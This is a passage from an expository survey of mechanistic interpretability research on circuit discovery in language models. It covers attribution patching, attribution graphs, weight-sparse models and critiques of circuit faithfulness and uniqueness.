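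ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its measure, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The ablation method also mattered. Two tiny transformers were built to run known programs, so their circuits were already known. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs.

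ACDC is also slow, because every connection needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from gradients. If a unit's activation is *a* on the original prompt and *a*′ on the contrasting one, then

change in *m* ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

with the derivative taken at *a*. Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward run supplies the derivatives for every unit or connection at once.

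The estimate assumes that *m* changes along a straight line between *a* and *a*′. Suppose that *m* rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 3 and then stays level. If *a* is 4 and *a*′ is 0, patching lowers *m* by 3. But the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients, which takes more compute, averages the slope at several points between the two values. At activations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the slopes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Multiplying by the change in activation, −4, gives the correct answer of −3.

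Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measured the error in attribution patching's estimates on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Attribution patching still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This may be because a search can work with inaccurate estimates if they rank the connections well. The hand-found circuits may also be wrong in places, as both papers acknowledge.

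Attribution patching does not work with KL divergence, because before any patching the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching with another measure to discard most connections, then running ACDC on those that remain. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most SAE features, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues later used another gradient method, RelP, for neurons.

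None of these methods explains what the parts of a circuit do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which looks for a similar circuit in a non-transformer model, calls this the major downside of automated search. ACDC can return the name movers as nodes in a graph, but a researcher still has to work out that they move names.

### How this differs from studying neurons

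In a neuron study, researchers usually start with a part of the model and try to find out what it does. In most circuit studies since Wang and colleagues', researchers have started with a behaviour and looked for the parts that produce it. Starting with a behaviour makes it easier to ignore irrelevant parts, but researchers can only study behaviours they have thought to test. A description of a neuron might reveal something nobody was looking for, such as a response to an unexpected topic.

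Circuit studies also explain connections. The name movers attend to "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", and the S-inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition. Separate descriptions of what activates each unit would not show this chain. They can also miss redundancy, as with the group of neurons in Llama that promote words beginning with a vowel. Mueller and colleagues point out that testing every neuron individually is straightforward, but that *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

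Neuron descriptions rely mostly on correlations between a neuron's activation and the text, although researchers sometimes check them with ablations. Circuit studies rely mainly on interventions, which are better evidence that a part contributes to the output. But the measured effect depends on what replaces the original activation and on which other parts could take over the role of the one changed. Interventions on matched prompts can also hide whatever the prompts have in common. In the indirect object study, both kinds of sentence called for a name, so the search was not designed to find what makes the model expect a name.

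A neuron description is supposed to hold for any text, though it often doesn't. A circuit explains behaviour on a particular set of prompts, and the same unit may do something else on other prompts. On repeated random tokens, GPT-2 small's induction heads help predict the next token by copying. In the indirect object circuit, the same heads supply information about the position of "John". Wang and colleagues also found that when the extra sentence repeated "Mary", the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well. Their original prompts could not have revealed this. Attribution graphs, a more recent method, are even narrower because each one describes the model's behaviour on a single prompt.

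## Can circuits be found in large models?

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit in a model with 117 million parameters, and they needed many rounds of patching to explain one narrow behaviour. The question of whether this kind of work scales has three parts:

- Model size: do the methods still find circuits in a model hundreds of times larger?
- Range of behaviours: can they explain most of what a model does, or only a few simple tasks?
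- Human effort: how long does a person need for each explanation?

A method can scale well in one respect and badly in another. For example, it might run on a huge model but still require weeks of work per prompt.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried existing circuit analysis methods on Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They studied multiple-choice questions, a task that only the largest version of Chinchilla could do. On a standard test, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter of the answer, and 32% when scored on the answer's text. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%.

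The researchers studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it recalls the answer. Because the final logits are a sum of contributions, they could calculate how much each head and MLP layer raised the right letter's logit relative to the average for A, B, C and D. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's letter.

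The most informative components were "correct letter" heads, which attended from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raised its logit. Earlier "content gatherer" heads carried information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads used it to pick the label. Some cruder heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer was.

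Lieberum and colleagues then studied what information a correct letter head uses. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the labels should not matter. Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference, as expected. But when random capitals replaced A to D, patching the simplified queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though the model also did the task poorly. The heads therefore respond partly to list position and partly to the particular letters.

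Lieberum and colleagues ran circuit-analysis tools on a model about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small and found sensible components. They were much less successful at explaining the computation than at finding these components. Their explanation covered only the last steps and treated each MLP layer as a single unit. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. They described the work as very labour-intensive and called for more automation.

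### Do circuits stay the same as models grow?

If large models use the same circuits as small ones, researchers could do most of their work on small models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four simple tasks, including the indirect object task and completing a year with a later one. For each model and task, they used a gradient-based method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

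Name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens in all the models that learned the indirect object task. Some heads later lost this function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers measured each of its steps separately. For example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and compared the damage with that from ablating every head that could influence the name movers. The scores stayed fairly stable over training and were generally above 50%, and they were also high in the larger models. But these tests start from the known algorithm, so they are better at confirming that it is present than at revealing another algorithm alongside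 it.

The circuits differed in detail between models. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers hurt performance by lowering the right name's logit, but similar heads in Pythia helped by lowering the wrong name's. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

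The results from Tigges and colleagues give some reason to expect that an algorithm found in a small model will also appear in a larger one, but not that the same heads will implement it. They are limited evidence about harder behaviours, because the tasks were chosen so that even small models could do them, and the paper notes that complex tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. All the models also came from one family with the same training data.

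### Circuits made of learned features

Whole heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and each may do several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore built "sparse feature circuits" from SAE features.

Finer units made the circuits useful for editing. In a method named SHIFT, a person reads descriptions of the features a classifier relies on and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The classifier then worked better on new data. Marks and colleagues also automated the search for behaviours and found thousands of circuits without choosing the tasks by hand.

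This extends the range of behaviours considerably, but listing thousands of circuits falls far short of explaining them. Small feature circuits also leave a lot out. The 86-node circuit, for example, had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Fuller circuits can be very large. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that explaining a behaviour with this method takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

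### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing learned features on a single prompt, along with a set of case studies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, which starts by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The imitation of layer *k*'s output is

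*y*′ₖ = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢₖ

where the sum covers all features in layer *k* or earlier, *f*ᵢ is a feature's activation and *d*ᵢₖ is the direction it adds at layer *k*. Training works as for an ordinary transcoder, but with the error summed over all layers.

The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is shorter explanations. When a model repeats or strengthens the same information over several layers, ordinary transcoders show a long chain of near-identical features. On a prompt about capitals, one such chain had seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The average path from input to output on that prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the original model may perform those repeated steps, in which case the shorter graph misrepresents them.

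The model with its MLPs swapped for the transcoder is called the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model, on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore make three adjustments:

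1. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The node supplies the missing amount, but it has no description and no inputs of its own.
2. They freeze attention, so that each head attends to the same positions as in the original run.
3. They freeze the rescaling steps between layers.

The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The adjusted model is useful because its features interact simply. As with ordinary transcoders, one feature's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight, but this weight also covers routes through attention heads, so it is fixed only for that prompt. The influences on a feature add up exactly to its input before the model applies the threshold that decides whether the feature is active.

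The edges of an attribution graph show influences between tokens, features, error nodes and output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They first convert the inputs to each node into shares, ignoring their signs, then multiply the shares along every path to the output. In an invented example, the logit for "Austin" receives 6 from a "say Austin" feature and 2 from an error node. The feature receives 3 from "Texas" and 1 from "capital". The "say Austin" feature has 75% of the influence on the logit, and "Texas" has 75% of that, or about 56%.

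By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the number of edges by about 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Ameisen and colleagues call the second column "completeness". This is different from the ablation score of the same name, and here a high value is good. Finally, a researcher labels the remaining features and groups those with similar roles into "supernodes".

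Tracing circuits with transcoders takes a lot of computing to set up, because a new transcoder must be trained to imitate each model. "Circuit Tracing" estimates that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100, an AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The second estimate assumes more features and more training text. Larger models were also harder to imitate. The best transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and an error of 11.5%, while the best for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

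Ameisen and colleagues also tried building graphs from the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations. Transcoder features did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction, but they still expected neuron graphs to produce plenty of insights.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could do this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

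Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence for both a two-step route and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Their simplified graph contains both. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin".

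The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

| Features suppressed | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" barely changes | – |
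| "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |

A more demanding test swapped the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied on the shortcut alone, it should not have given California's capital after the swap.

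These interventions were strong. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, although a transcoder feature is never negative in ordinary use. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required larger changes. Their method of intervening also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features, so they treat the change in the model's answer as the best evidence.

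Even this clear example leaves out a lot. One of the "Texas" features mainly responds to text about the state's laws and government, which has little to do with the question. Another late feature lowers the logit of "Austin" where the word is likely to come next, perhaps to keep the model from becoming too confident. Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why attention heads move information about Texas to the end of the prompt.

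In another case study, the model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

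### How often the method works

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then the explanations covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method's developers made this rough estimate using prompts they chose, so the rate for arbitrary text could be quite different.

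Several problems account for the failures, and Ameisen and colleagues give an example of each:

- Frozen attention can hide the main step. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model singled out that option.
- Error nodes can swamp the graph. In a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
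- Inactive features can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default and which features for familiar names switch off. A graph of active features doesn't show what has been switched off.
- Features can be too narrow. On twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

The first failure concerns the same kind of question that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla. By patching attention heads, they identified the ones that pick out the right label, a step that attribution graphs take as given. Attribution graphs are therefore better than patching at explaining what MLPs compute, but worse at explaining how the model picks the label.

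The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the resulting vectors in the replacement and original models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore better for generating hypotheses than for making precise predictions, and Ameisen and colleagues use them that way.

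Lindsey and colleagues found that an experienced user could often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though further tests took longer. Anthropic estimated a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts with only tens of words, while the written reasoning of modern models can run to thousands. This approach is much faster than starting a research project for each behaviour, as earlier circuit studies did, but still far too slow to cover a model's everyday use.

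### Automating the interpretation

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of open models. Users can explore the graphs on a website, Neuronpedia, and can use the library to set features to chosen values and observe the effect on the output. The library works only on models for which someone has already trained transcoders. Researchers have since traced similar two-step circuits for state capitals in Gemma 2 2B, using transcoder features, and in Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons.

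The slowest remaining step was deciding what the nodes mean and which belong together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated it by describing each unit in terms of its role on the prompts under study. Their method can use any kind of unit, and their experiments used neurons. For every unit, it computes two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation, and how much the unit contributed to each likely output token. It then proceeds as follows:

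1. For each pair of units, compare the two input lists and the two output lists, and combine the similarities with a harmonic mean. Treat negative similarities as zero.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group similar units. The researcher chooses the number of groups.
3. Have an explainer write several descriptions of each group and a simulator score them, as in studies of single neurons. Keep the best one.

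The harmonic mean keeps units with similar inputs but different effects in separate groups. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. With 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

On the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues compared human and automatic descriptions of eight groups of neurons, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". For what activates a group, the average scores were almost the same, at 0.779 for humans and 0.774 for the language model. For what a group does to the output, the automatic descriptions scored higher, at 0.812 compared with 0.648, but they had an advantage because the researchers had selected them for their scores. The researchers also used the method to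 find groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice, and they could steer the model with these groups. They repeated some of their analyses on Qwen3 32B.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, a description of each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B and asked it to sort the features into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585.

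They tested this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The language model produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others it missed the relevant features, and in the last the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

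On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored at least as well as the human ones on most measures. In one test, a language model had to pick out the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of the 50 most influential features and 67% for human groups. This comparison favours the automatic method because it formed its groups from the descriptions, whereas people also consider how features connect. In a test based on text that activates the features, both scored about 82%.

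Automation lets researchers study prompts that nobody chose for their mechanisms. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia excerpts and had another language model rate how interesting each was. They reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river features were active although the text had not mentioned water. Further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been representing the river in advance.

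A graph that took hours to label can therefore now be labelled for cents, at least as a first draft. The range of behaviours covered has grown less. On arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure, and Patel and colleagues tested only one small model and one annotator. Automatic labelling also doesn't add what the graph leaves out, such as how attention patterns form.

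### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to have simple circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which limited the model's ability to spread a concept over many entries.

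The sparse models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To extract a circuit, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep, balancing error on the task against the size of the circuit. It replaced the activations of all other nodes with their averages. Each node was a very small part of the model, such as a single neuron or one entry that an attention head reads, and every nonzero weight between two nodes counted as a connection. At the same error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

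One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a quoted string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

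A circuit for closing lists shows how an explanation can lead to new predictions. The model must output one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list nested inside another. In this explanation, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets. If each opening bracket gives a signal of 1 and every other token gives 0, two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket.

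The unpruned model made this mistake. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. Correct predictions about the unpruned model on new inputs are much stronger evidence for a circuit than its small size.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model was both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

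They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, training the two with "bridges" that translate activations between them before each attention and MLP block. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to its value for single marks and translated the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The results suggest that the two models share some representations, but both models were small, and successfully changing one signal does not show that they use the same circuit.

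### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A replication in February 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look interpretable. It also raised a serious objection to the pruning algorithm, which searches for any set of nodes that performs the task and so can find a circuit that the full model does not use.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model had no reason to learn.

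Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. In the complete model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when the model predicted the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at the name. An explanation of this circuit would miss how the complete model finds the name.

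The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they used the second rule. Repeating the search from a different random start could change which rule the circuit used.

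These experiments used small models and mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. They cast doubt on the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues had warned that their ablations were an imperfect test of faithfulness. They had also shown that removing a circuit's nodes from the complete model badly damaged the model's performance, which is evidence that the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role there as in the isolated circuit. The bracket circuit has better support, because predictions based on it held in the complete model.

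One proposed remedy is to test a circuit by removing random or deliberately damaging combinations of the nodes outside it, rather than all of them at once, so that the circuit can't depend on one convenient set of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues do this with weight components. The search for damaging combinations needs some limits, or it could exploit random noise to break even a correct circuit. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under such a test. Attribution graphs may be less vulnerable because their pruning does not directly optimize performance on a task, but they too need tests on prompts not used to build the explanation.

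## When does a circuit explanation count as correct?

Pruning can find a circuit that performs a task differently from the full model, so a faithful circuit can still be the wrong explanation. A circuit explanation usually implies that the circuit can produce the behaviour alone, that the model cannot produce it without the circuit, and that every part contributes in the way its label describes. Experiments could refute any of these claims, but the result often depends on how researchers run the experiment, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

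### Faithfulness depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit retained 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this figure using other reasonable methods:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
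| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average activations over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last change concerns only whether to average before or after computing the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we score each sentence first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

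Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, so ablating connections fits their claim better than ablating heads. Other choices about how to ablate have no clearly correct answer, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, with zero ablation, the indirect object circuit must also include whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation preserves that expectation.

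This also explains why Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers with zero ablation but not with patching. One of these transformers calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x", and one of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Patching from another input therefore leaves this information unchanged, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the original list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a list suited to patching, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

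A faithfulness score is therefore still informative, but only about a particular set of prompts, a particular ablation and a particular measure of performance.

### Six circuits under formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a good circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse.
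- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added.

They tested six circuits. Two were the known circuits in the tiny transformers, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

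| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Completing a year with a later one | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Only the two circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

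Easier tests gave better results. Both of these circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Ablating any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

The strict tests have weaknesses too. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does better than the full model, but not by how much, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

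The criteria that Wang and colleagues used can also give counterintuitive results. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed incomplete circuits that become complete when some of their parts are removed. They also found that a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller one that meets the same three criteria.

### When other parts compensate

An ablation can give a misleading measure of what a part contributes, because the rest of the model may respond to the change. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, backup heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour in whole attention layers during factual recall, where ablating one layer increased another's effect on the output. This behaviour, known as self-repair, is surprising because the model never encounters such ablations in normal use.

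*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair on ordinary text by comparing a head's direct contribution to a logit with the change in the logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly contributes 2 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 1.5. In Pythia 1B, other parts of the model partly compensated for many later-layer heads on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The same pattern appeared in models of other sizes and families.

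A small effect from ablation therefore does not show that a head did little in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact model or the ones that replace it, and the answer depends on what the researcher wants to explain. An explanation of why the model gave a particular answer can leave out backup heads that played no part, and measuring direct contributions in an unaltered run helps to build it. Explaining what it would take to stop the model from giving that answer requires including the backup heads, and ablating groups of heads helps with this.

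### How many explanations fit one small network?

Circuit studies usually refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

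1. Circuit first: they tried every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
2. Algorithm first: they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, with 159 different matches between them.

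One neuron can be interpreted as several different logic gates because its activation takes more than two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. If activations above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only those above 1.5 count, it computes AND. Either interpretation can be valid as long as the later neurons also have consistent interpretations.

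The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Describing the neuron as adding its inputs would cover both interpretations in the example, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only interpretations as logic gates. Two circuits also count as different if one has an extra, harmless connection. However, choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation under the circuit-first search. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks but also has far more parts, so it is unclear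 whether it would have more or fewer explanations than these small networks.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that the problem is not limited to logic gates, though this network is still much simpler than a language model.

### Why incompatible circuits can all pass

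*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Three circuits reproduce the model's normal behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. They come apart only when a researcher sets the neurons by hand:

| Circuit | Input 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
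|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the only correct answer and give no reason to choose A over B. Adding interventions solves the problem in this case. But in a large network, where one route may matter only in certain contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

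Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept multiple explanations, provided that each is good enough for predicting or controlling the model. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system differently but make the same predictions. Another response is to set stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. Researchers could also rely on several kinds of evidence instead of a single score. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

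Accepting multiple explanations is reasonable if they also agree on the new cases that matter. The pruned pronoun circuits disagreed on sentences about two people of the same gender. A researcher who had found only one of these circuits would not know that its predictions on new inputs were arbitrary.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested so many locations, without correcting for the number of tests, that some matched by chance.

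*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs similar controls, because many of its methods also produce plausible explanations of random networks, as with SAE features. The paper proposes running the same analysis on copies of the model with random weights, then calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

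If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

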